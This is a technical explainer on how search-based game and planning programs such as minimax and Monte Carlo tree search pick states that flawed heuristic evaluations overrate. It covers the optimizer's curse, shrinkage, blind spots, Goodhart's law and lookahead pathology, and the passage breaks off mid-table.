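# How search-based planners exploit errors in hand-designed heuristic evaluations

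## What is a heuristic evaluation, and how does a search use it?

A search-based planner is a program that chooses an action by working out what could follow from it. Chess engines are the oldest example. They try a move, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and play the move whose consequences look best. Route planners and schedulers do the same without an opponent. A planner can rarely follow the consequences to the end, so at some point it stops and scores the states it has reached with a *heuristic evaluation*, a rule that rates a state without looking further ahead. For most of the field's history, people wrote these rules by hand.

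A heuristic evaluation is always somewhat wrong. Its errors might not matter much if the planner used it only once, but the planner compares thousands or millions of scores and acts on the best. A state can get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluation overrates it. This raises the question of whether planners end up choosing states because of the evaluation's errors, and whether more search reduces this problem or makes it worse.

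### Why a search has to stop

In a *game tree*, each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. The root is the current position, and the tree ends where the game ends. In a game without chance or hidden information, every position has a *true value*, which is the result under best play by both sides (a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw). In principle, one can find this value by working backwards from the finished games.

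*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains why nobody can do this for chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly $10^3$ continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives $10^{120}$. A machine that examined one continuation per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical, since it would need around $10^{43}$ entries.

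A few games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column; if every count is even, the player to move is lost. That rule is an exact evaluation, and a machine that has it needs to look only one move ahead. Chess has no known rule of this kind, and Shannon proposed an approximate one:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\Delta M + \dots$$

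Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves available. The king has a weight of 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

Suppose White is a knight up and two pawns down, has one isolated pawn where Black has none, and has 35 legal moves against Black's 30. The formula gives $3 - 2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = +1$, an advantage worth about a pawn. This score does not show whether White can force a win. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 his rough estimates and thought one could probably find counter-examples to any chess principle.

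An evaluation like this is *hand-designed*, meaning that people chose both the features and the weights. A *learned* evaluation gets its numbers by fitting to data, usually as the weights of a neural network. The two approaches can be combined by writing the features by hand and fitting only the weights. Shannon considered a higher-level program that would adjust the weights based on the results of games, but he found the methods people had thought of by then impractical.

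### Minimax search with numbers

The oldest way to combine search with an evaluation is *minimax search*. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves, scores the positions at that depth, and passes the scores back up the tree on the assumption that White picks the highest and Black the lowest. Writing $h(s)$ for the heuristic score of a state $s$ and $u(s)$ for the real result of a finished game, the value of $s$ with $d$ moves of lookahead left is

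$$V_d(s) = \begin{cases} u(s) & \text{if the game is over at } s \\ h(s) & \text{if } d = 0 \\ \max_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions one move on. $V_d(s)$ is a *backed-up value*, which the search has assembled from scores further down.

In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores among the replies to each move are +1, −7 and −6. The other six scores in this table are invented to fill out the example.

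| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +2, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, +10 | −7 |
| C | −6, −2, +5 | −6 |

Black will answer B with the reply that leads to −7, so B's two higher scores don't affect its value. White plays A, and the backed-up value of the root is +1. Real programs skip part of this work. Once they find that A is worth +1, the −7 alone rules out B, and they need not score B's other replies. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, returns exactly the value that full minimax would, so errors in the scores affect both results in the same way.

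The procedure never checks whether +1 is right. Shannon saw that the score can be badly wrong if the lookahead ends just after White has captured Black's queen and Black's next move would recapture. The formula then scores White nine pawns ahead, although the recapture would leave the material level. This is a *systematic error*, one that recurs in every position of a certain kind, here every position in the middle of an exchange, unlike *random error*, which varies by chance from state to state. A program that maximises this score therefore tends to favour lines that end just before a recapture. Shannon proposed applying the formula only in *quiescent* positions, where no capture or other forcing move is pending, and searching further until the position settles.

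### One iteration of Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax depends heavily on a decent evaluation, and for some games, especially Go, people struggled for decades to write one. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) came out of that difficulty in 2006. It grows its tree one node at a time and more often explores the moves that have led to good results so far. Instead of a hand-written evaluation, it can use *playouts*, which are quick and often random completions of the game from the state being evaluated. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes MCTS as a loop of three steps.

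*Selection* starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one action at each node. The standard rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. In the notation of Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, the search moves to the child $j$ with the largest

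$$\text{UCT}_j = \bar{X}_j + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar{X}_j$ is the average of the results returned through child $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1 and from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move; $n$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of visits to the parent and the child; and $C_p$ is a positive constant that sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for less-visited moves, which shrinks each time the search visits $j$ and grows slowly when it visits $j$'s siblings. A child with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every move at least once.

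For example, a root might have 100 visits and two moves, the first with 90 visits and an average of 0.60, the second with 10 visits and an average of 0.50. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, the value Kocsis and Szepesvári used in their proof, the bonuses are about 0.45 and 1.36, for totals of 1.05 and 1.86. The search picks the second move despite its lower average, because ten visits give little evidence of its value.

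*Evaluation* begins when the descent reaches a state that the search has not visited. The search adds the state to the tree and scores it using a playout, a hand-designed heuristic or a neural network. If the game has ended in that state, the search uses the real result instead of an estimate.

*Back-up* passes the new score up the path the search has just taken, adding one to each node's visit count and including the score in its average. If the new state scores 0.90, the second move's average rises from 0.50 to $(10 \times 0.50 + 0.90)/11 \approx 0.54$, and the root's from 0.590 to 0.593. The loop repeats until the *search budget* runs out. For MCTS, this budget is usually a set number of iterations or seconds. The program then plays the move with the best average or the most visits. Browne and colleagues note that these are usually, though not always, the same move.

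MCTS uses an average where minimax uses a minimum, and the two can rank moves differently. In the table above, equal visits to all nine positions would give B an average of +4 against +2 for A, even though B is the blunder. MCTS corrects this because UCT applies the same rule from Black's side at Black's nodes, so visits concentrate on the reply that leads to −7. Once that reply has received roughly half of B's visits, B's average drops below A's. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that in problems of finite length the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of iterations grows, but this does not guarantee that a search of a few thousand iterations has overcome the errors in its scores.

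*Exploitation* has two meanings here. UCT has its roots in the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Researchers call playing the machine that has paid best so far *exploitation* and trying machines that might be better *exploration*. $\bar{X}_j$ is the exploitation term in the formula. Exploiting an *evaluation* means choosing actions because the evaluation errs in their favour. Minimax can do this in the half-finished queen exchange even though it has no bandit rule, while a UCT search with flawless scores exploits in the bandit sense at every node but has no evaluation errors to exploit.

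### Too high, wrong, or worse with more search

Someone who says that a search is fooled by its evaluation may mean that the value it arrives at is too high, that it chooses the wrong action, or that its choices get worse as it searches more. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. To see why, suppose a planner chooses by score among four options, A to D, whose true values are 2, 5, 3 and 4.

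| Error in the evaluation | Scores of A, B, C, D | Choice | Score minus true value of the choice | Value lost by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 3, 4 | B | 0 | 0 |
| +3 on every option | 5, 8, 6, 7 | B | +3 | 0 |
| +3 on C only | 2, 5, 6, 4 | C | +3 | 2 |
| −4 on B only | 2, 1, 3, 4 | D | 0 | 1 |

Adding 3 to every score makes every value wrong but doesn't change the choice. The same holds in a deeper tree, because every maximum, minimum and average above the frontier also rises by 3, and the UCT bonus depends only on visit counts. Only uneven errors can lead the planner to a worse choice. Such an error need not be an *over-valuation* (a score or backed-up value above the true value, from the chooser's viewpoint). In the last row, the planner's estimate for the option it takes is exactly right, but it still passes over a better one.

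The error in the harmless case can still cause a bad choice, because real searches mix heuristic scores with exact results. Suppose the search has followed B to the end of the game, so its 5 is exact, while the other three scores still include the extra 3. The scores become 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the planner chooses the option scored 7, which is really worth 4, over a certain 5.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes experiments by Sadikov and colleagues on the chess endgame of king and rook against king. Searching deeper could make the backed-up values less accurate but still improve the decisions. The proposed explanation, given in the table's second row, was that the bias was similar across the whole search frontier and so did not change the order of the moves.

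Calling a score "too high" requires care because the score and the true value may be on different scales. Shannon's formula measures a chess position in pawns, but the position's true value is a win, draw or loss, so a score of +1 is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies what it should predict. Version 15.1 of the chess engine Stockfish stopped equating +1 with one pawn and instead tied it to the likelihood of winning, which can be checked against results. An inflated value also doesn't prove that the heuristic is biased. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to produce an inflated value even when each estimate is right on average, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*.

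Testing the claim about more search requires comparing budgets. If a program picks C at both depth 2 and depth 8, its evaluation is bad, but the extra depth did not worsen its choice. A program shows *lookahead pathology* if a larger search budget leads to worse decisions on balance over many positions, such as picking B at depth 2 but C at depth 8. This would be surprising. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, calls the idea that deeper search improves the answer a basic assumption of the design, and Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that deeper search has almost always produced stronger players in popular games such as chess and checkers.

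### Where hand-designed evaluations stand now

Top chess engines no longer use hand-written evaluations. The open-source engine Stockfish relied on one until 2020, when its developers announced a neural network in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. They kept the old rules unchanged alongside the network for several releases, then removed them from the development version in the summer of 2023. *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers' note on the change, which is carried on the site Next Chess Move, described the rules as probably the best of their class but unimportant for the engine's strength. The rules made up roughly a quarter of the code, and by then the engine used them only when a difference in material had nearly decided the game. The first official release without them was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

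Chess engines with learned evaluations still rely on search. Stockfish 18 (2026) uses a neural network whose training can draw on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Lc0. On the fastest hardware, it searches more than 500 million positions per second.

Hand-designed heuristics are still used in *classical planning*, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, as in logistics or puzzles. Asai (2026), in *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning*, counts heuristics from the 2000s among the state of the art and uses them in his own planner. One is $h^{FF}$, which estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem in which no action undoes anything. Lower estimates are better, so these heuristics over-value a state when their estimate is too low. For game-playing MCTS,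 Asai lists hand-crafted heuristics as one standard way to score a new state, either directly or at the end of a playout that the program cuts short.

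## Why does picking the highest-scoring state overstate its value?

Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. The paper is about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate, but the argument applies to any chooser and any kind of estimate.

### The best of several unbiased estimates

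Suppose $n$ options have true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, and each has an estimate $V_i$ that is correct on average. A hand-designed evaluation always gives the same state the same score, so "on average" here means across many different states, some of which it overrates and others it underrates.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is too high on average. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

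$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The choice of $b$ doesn't depend on the estimates, so $V_b - \mu_b$ averages zero, and the excess on the left therefore averages at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this excess averages exactly zero only if the errors never change the choice.

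The size of the excess is easiest to work out when all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner is then simply picking the largest of $n$ random errors, and the expected excess is

$$m_n\,\sigma, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Smith and Winkler put it at $0.85\sigma$ for 3 options and $1.54\sigma$ for 10. For 100 options it is $2.51\sigma$, which is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws that Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists. With three options, the winner's estimate avoids being too high only if all three errors are zero or negative, which happens one time in eight. With ten options it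 happens about one time in a thousand.

The excess grows slowly. Going from 10 options to 100 adds less than one $\sigma$, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about $0.7\sigma$.

### Errors that options share

Two chess positions that are one move apart have most of their pieces on the same squares. An evaluation that misjudges the pawn structure in one will probably misjudge it in the other. To model this, split each error into a part that all the options share and a part of its own:

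$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

$Z$ and the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two options. The shared part, $Z$, moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option scores highest, and its mean is zero. The expected excess therefore comes only from the separate parts, the $Z_i$, and shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n\,\sigma$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the highest-scoring of ten options is overrated by $0.77\sigma$ on average instead of $1.54\sigma$.

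Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner then picks an overestimated option. If both errors always go in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the overestimates and underestimates average out to zero.

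If the heuristic overrates every option by the same amount, it overstates the winner's value by that amount but doesn't change the ranking. This may have happened in the rook endgame.

### Inflated values and bad choices

The excess is largest when the true values are equal. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$. An error in their simulation made the expected excesses they printed for this case too small, and their 2007 correction replaced them. The original numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. In this table, $\Delta$ and the excess are in units of $\sigma$.

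| $\Delta$ | Expected excess, corrected | Expected excess, as first printed | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The excess is largest in the top row, where the options are equally good and the planner loses nothing by picking any of them. At $\Delta = 1$ the excess is smaller, but the planner picks an inferior option 27% of the time and loses at least $\sigma$ each time. At $\Delta = 3$ a mistake would lose even more value, but mistakes hardly ever happen. The size of the excess is therefore a poor indicator of how much value the planner loses through its choices.

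Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes a similar point about decision trees in which chance events alternate with choices. Someone who picks the better-looking option at each choice is deciding sensibly given the available information, but will overestimate the value of the whole tree. Averaging over the chance events doesn't remove this bias. If every branch ends in a choice between two equally good options with independent errors, each branch is overrated by $0.56\sigma$ in expectation, and so is the average of a thousand branches. In a two-player game, the opponent's nodes bias the estimate downward, because the minimum of several noisy scores tends to be too low. The net effect depends on the shape of the tree.

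### Pulling each estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one knew about the options beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of states follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$ (the *prior*), and the estimate adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected true value of an option with estimate $V$ is then

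$$\hat\mu = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because every estimate moves towards the prior mean. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between states, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the errors are much larger, nearly all of a high score's excess over the prior mean is probably luck, and the formula removes nearly all of that excess.

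The formula doesn't depend on how many options the planner compared, even though the excess grows with $n$. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, uses a simulation to show why this is right. He set $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, which makes the fraction 1/5, and in each of 1,000 runs drew ten true values and a noisy observation of each. From half of the runs he kept one pair at random, and from the other half he kept the pair with the highest observation. The slope of true value against observation was 0.19 for the random pairs and 0.20 for the selected ones. Selection favors higher observations, but an observation of a given size predicts the same true value whether or not it was the highest.

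Senn's set-up also shows that more search can improve the planner's choice while increasing the overstatement of its value. The best-scoring of 10 states has an expected score of 3.44 and an expected true value of 0.69, an overstatement of about 2.8. For the best of 100, the expected score is 5.61 and the expected true value is 1.12, an overstatement of about 4.5.

When every option has the same prior and $\sigma$, shrinkage corrects the planner's value estimates without changing their ranking, so the planner makes the same choice. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's result, thought this would be the usual outcome, but noted that a high estimate can overtake a higher one if it is more certain.

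For example, take a prior with $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, and two moves. One leads to a quiet position that scores 2.0, and the evaluation is fairly accurate in quiet positions, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The other leads to a position with many threats that scores 2.5, where the evaluation is less accurate, with $\sigma = 2$.

| Position | Score | $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
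| Quiet | 2.0 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Tangled | 2.5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.5 |

A planner that chooses by raw score picks the tangled position, while one that chooses by corrected value picks the quiet position, which has an expected value 1.1 higher. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that, in general, choosing by corrected values does at least as well on average as choosing by raw ones if the prior is right.

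That condition is hard to meet because the planner must know how true values vary and how large the errors are in each kind of state. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where these distributions would come from. If the prior is wider than the real spread of true values, the fraction is too close to 1 and part of the overestimate remains.

The correction also depends on how the options are related. In one of Senn's examples, the highest observation is 3 and the others average 1, with a prior mean of 0, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. From the same observations, the corrected value of the top option is 2 if we assume the options' true values are independent, but 1.01 if we assume there are 100 options that all share one unknown true value.

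Statisticians who analyse online experiments have the same problem when they pick the best-performing treatments and estimate their effects from the same data. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, partly to make the results depend less on the choice of prior.

### Blind spots

So far we have assumed that the evaluation's errors average zero in every kind of state. This is false for Shannon's formula in the middle of a queen exchange, where it is wrong in the same direction every time. We call a kind of state a *blind spot* if the evaluation consistently scores it far too high.

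A blind spot can be rare and still matter a great deal to a planner that looks at many states. If one state in 1,000 falls in it, the chance that $n$ independent candidates include at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

Suppose all states are equally good, ordinary scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a state in the blind spot scores exactly $10\sigma$ too high. The planner then picks a blind-spot state almost every time the search finds one.

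| Candidates | Chance of at least one blind-spot state | Expected excess from ordinary errors alone | Expected excess with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $1.54\sigma$ | $1.6\sigma$ |
| 100 | 10% | $2.51\sigma$ | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 63% | $3.24\sigma$ | $7.5\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | $3.85\sigma$ | $10\sigma$ |

With 10 candidates, one would hardly notice the blind spot. With 10,000, it determines the result.

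More search can also make the planner's choice worse. Suppose the states in the blind spot are really $3\sigma$ worse than the others, so they still score $7\sigma$ above an ordinary state's true value. The planner's average loss is then $0.03\sigma$ with 10 candidates, $1.9\sigma$ with 1,000 and about $3\sigma$ with 10,000. The example is tilted towards this result because all the ordinary states are equally good, so a larger search has nothing better to find. In a real problem, it would also find better states, and the outcome would depend on whether the planner chose those or the blind-spot states more often.

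States in a search tree aren't independent candidates either. If 10,000 states came in 100 families of 100, and each family lay either wholly inside the blind spot or wholly outside it, the search would have only 100 independent chances, and the probability of hitting the blind spot would drop from near certainty to about 10%. In a two-player game, a position that the evaluation overrates for White can't raise the backed-up value if Black has an alternative that scores lower.

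### Why shrinking every score alike does not help

Multiplying every score's distance from the mean by the same fraction keeps the scores in the same order, so a blind-spot state that ranked first still ranks first.

The shrunken value is wrong as well, because the fraction reflects how large errors are in typical states. A designer might measure $\sigma$ by comparing scores with true values on a sample of positions. The blind spot covers only one state in 1,000, so a random sample of 100 would include no states from it about nine times in ten. Even a huge sample would change the estimate little, since errors of $10\sigma$ in those states raise the average squared error only from $\sigma^2$ to about $1.1\sigma^2$. With $\tau = \sigma$, the fraction falls from 0.50 to 0.48. A state in the blind spot whose true value is average scores $10\sigma$ above the mean, and its corrected value is still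 $4.8\sigma$ above the mean.

A planner that knew how common the blind spot was and how far off its scores were could use Bayes' rule to correct for it. With $\tau = \sigma$ again, a score $4\sigma$ above the mean predicts a true value $2\sigma$ above it. A score $10\sigma$ above the mean predicts a roughly average state, because the blind spot produces such scores far more often than ordinary variation does. Past a certain point, a higher score predicts a lower true value, which is one argument for restrained selection, in which a planner settles for a good score instead of the highest. But a designer who knew this much about the blind spot could probably have fixed the evaluation.

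### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The difference between these two kinds of error has a counterpart in work on *Goodhart's law*, the observation, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, two of which need nothing more than selection by an imperfect measure. (The others involve someone who intervenes in what causes the measure, or another agent with different goals.)

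In *regressional Goodhart*, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection leads to states unlike the ordinary ones in which the measure tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. A simplified model may omit terms that hardly matter in ordinary cases but matter a lot in extreme ones, or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. Shannon's formula has the first problem because it omits pending captures.

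Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat and recommends using Bayes. These claims are compatible because shrinkage can stop a planner from expecting too much, but it can't recover the information that the noise destroyed, so the planner will still make some wrong choices. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. In the blind-spot table, for example, a test with 10 candidates would give little warning of what happens with 10,000.

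Hard selection can do harm even without a distinct blind spot. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge true values, and the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the top scores.

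## Does looking further ahead make the values or the choices worse?

The formulas for the optimizer's curse describe a single choice among many scores. Minimax search makes such choices at every layer, and the two players' choices push the values in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious whether the errors cancel or build up with depth.

Chess programs played better when they searched deeper, and in 1980 Beal wanted to explain why mathematically. He hoped to show that errors in the heuristic scores cancel out under minimax. But in a simple model of minimax, he found that the backed-up values were somewhat less trustworthy than the heuristic scores they came from. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko quote his reaction in *Search Versus Knowledge*: "This result is disappointing." Nau had independently found a large class of model games in which deeper search made the decisions worse as well.

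### A game in which deeper search plays worse

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) then looked for the effect in an actual game with a sensible evaluation. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search procedures. The board is a grid, and each square independently holds a 1 with probability of about 0.38 and otherwise a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second player does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. In a long game, a higher or lower probability of a 1 would make one player almost certain to win. The evaluation counts the 1s on the remaining board.

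Nau also devised an *incremental* version, with the same rules and evaluation but a different way of filling the board. Each move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Strong positions therefore tend to lead to other strong positions, as they seem to in chess.

For each version, Nau worked out how often minimax picks the winning move when the other move loses. These are his results for positions ten moves from the end. He calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and estimated the others from 3,200 simulated games.

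| Search depth | Correct choices, Pearl's game | Correct choices, incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a search to depth 8 does only a little better than a coin toss. A search to depth 9 stops one move before the end, where the number of 1s determines the result.

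The evaluation gets much more accurate further down the tree. A program that looks one move ahead chooses correctly 59% of the time when it is 15 moves from the end and 95% of the time when it is three moves from the end. The search to depth 8 therefore uses far more accurate scores than the search to depth 1, but it still makes worse choices. Searching deeper tended to help when the game had seven moves or fewer left.

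### How one level of search changes the error

Zuckerman and colleagues trace the problem to a single kind of position. In their model, every position is either won or lost, and the evaluation mislabels each one independently with probability $e$. A player with two moves looks one move ahead and labels the current position as won if either move seems to win.

| True situation | What has to go wrong | Probability | At $e = 0.1$ |
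|---|---|---|---|
| Both moves win | Both labels are wrong | $e^2$ | 0.01 |
| One move wins | The winning move's label is wrong and the other is right | $e(1-e)$ | 0.09 |
| Both moves lose | At least one label is wrong | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 0.19 |

If the player scored the current position directly, the chance of error would be 0.10 in all three cases. Looking ahead therefore makes the value more reliable in a won position and almost doubles the error in a lost one.

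The errors also go in opposite directions. The player can only undervalue a won position, by missing a win, and can only overvalue a lost one, by seeing a win that isn't there. A single false win is enough to overvalue a lost position because the player will pick that move, which is the optimizer's curse with only two possible scores. With ten losing moves instead of two, the chance of at least one false win is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

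Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game has positions of this kind, because the second player could never win if the first player never faced a lost position. They call the effect *local pathology* and expect to find some of it even in games where deeper search usually helps.

Over-valuing a lost position does no immediate harm, because the player loses whichever move they choose. The harm comes when the false value travels up the tree and affects a choice that does matter. To follow it, let $p$ be the probability that a search labels a won position as lost, and $q$ the probability that it labels a lost position as won, both from the viewpoint of the player to move there. At the frontier both equal $e$. If every won position has exactly one winning move, another level of search changes them to

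$$p' = q(1-p), \qquad q' = 1-(1-p)^2$$

If instead every move in a won position wins, the first formula becomes $p' = q^2$ and the second stays the same. Now take a player who has one winning move and one losing move, and who picks at random when the two get the same label. The chance of picking the losing move is $(p+q)/2$, where $p$ and $q$ refer to the positions right after the move. With $e = 0.1$, this gives:

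| Search depth | Wrong choices if won positions have one winning move | Wrong choices if every move in a won position wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 23% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.3% |

The evaluation is equally accurate in both columns and at every depth, so the difference comes entirely from the structure of the game. Errors increase with search depth when only one move keeps the win at every turn. They almost disappear when a won position is hard to lose, because several labels have to be wrong at once. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) gives one step of the second case. If the opponent wins with either reply after each of a player's two moves, the chance of error at the top is $1-(1-e^2)^2$, or about 2% for $e = 0.1$.

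The formula for $q'$ also helps explain a condition that Sadikov and colleagues credit to Schrüfer (1986). To avoid pathology, an evaluation must, among other things, almost never underrate a position for the player to move. If it rates a position as lost for the opponent when the opponent is winning, the player choosing a move will mistake that position for a win and move into it.

### King and rook against king

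A label of "won" or "lost" is a crude stand-in for the graded scores that chess programs use. Sadikov and colleagues therefore studied graded scores in a chess endgame for which the exact answers were available for comparison. In this endgame, White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king.

Their database covers all 28,056 positions with Black to move, counting mirror images and rotations of a position as one. For each position that White can win, it gives the number of moves to checkmate with best play by both sides, which is never more than 16. To turn this perfect table into an imperfect evaluation, they added normally distributed noise to every entry. The noise was symmetric, so each entry was as likely to be too high as too low. They made ten of these noisy tables, with standard deviations ranging from 0.25 to 20 moves.

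They then ran minimax on each table to depths of up to 32 plies (moves by one side), enough to cover the longest mate. A normal search could never go that deep, but they only had to store a value for each of the 28,056 positions and use the values from one depth to compute those two plies deeper. Apart from the table, the program could recognise only a stalemate or a lost rook, not checkmate.

With noise of less than three moves, the error in the values fell slightly, stayed level or rose as the search depth increased. With more noise, it only rose. These results look like pathology at first sight, because the error should have dropped towards zero if search improved the values.

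Sadikov and colleagues then checked the direction of the errors. Although the noise was symmetric, the values after the search were too optimistic for White at every noise level, and more so with noisier tables. Most of this bias appeared between depth 0, where the program only reads the table, and depth 2, where it first compares scores.

The bias comes from the lowest level of the search. In these experiments White always made the last choice before the frontier. White picks the move with the lowest estimated number of moves to mate, and that estimate tends to be too low. One level up, Black picks the highest value, which raises the estimate, but nearly all the values Black can choose from are already too low. The lowest of several noisy scores also varies less than a single score does, so noise raises the value Black picks by less than it would if Black were choosing among single scores.

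Since this bias was roughly the same for every position, it had little effect on the ranking of moves. Sadikov and colleagues subtracted it and measured the error again. With noise of less than three moves, the remaining error now fell sharply with depth and then levelled off. With more noise, it fell at first and later rose.

They also had the program play out all 25,233 winnable positions against a perfect defence and counted how many more moves White took than an optimal player would.

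| Noise in the table | Error before removing the bias | Error after removing the bias | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 moves | Fell slightly, stayed level or rose | Fell sharply, then levelled off | Improved with depth, then levelled off |
| More than 3 moves | Rose | Fell, then rose | Could not force mate within 50 moves |

With noise of only 0.25 moves, play was practically perfect without any search, so there was nothing to improve. For the other tables in the top row, looking further ahead inflated the values more but improved the choices.

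That is good evidence that inflated values needn't lead to bad choices, but the experiment favours minimax in two ways. The noise was random, so the table had no systematic errors for the search to exploit. And every line of play ended at the same depth, with the same player choosing last, which made the bias nearly uniform. Sadikov and colleagues suggest a test in which some lines end after White's choice and others after Black's, so that the bias would favour some moves over others and could change their ranking. Chess programs that extend the search until a position is quiet stop at uneven depths, so their bias may not be uniform.

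### What makes a game pathological

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) looked at the *branching factor*, the number of moves available in each position. He repeated the simulations with more ways to divide the board, for positions seven moves from the end.

| Moves available | Pearl's game, depth 1 | Pearl's game, depth 5 | Incremental game, depth 1 | Incremental game, depth 5 |
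|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 62.4% | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 56.9% | 94.8% | 99.4% |
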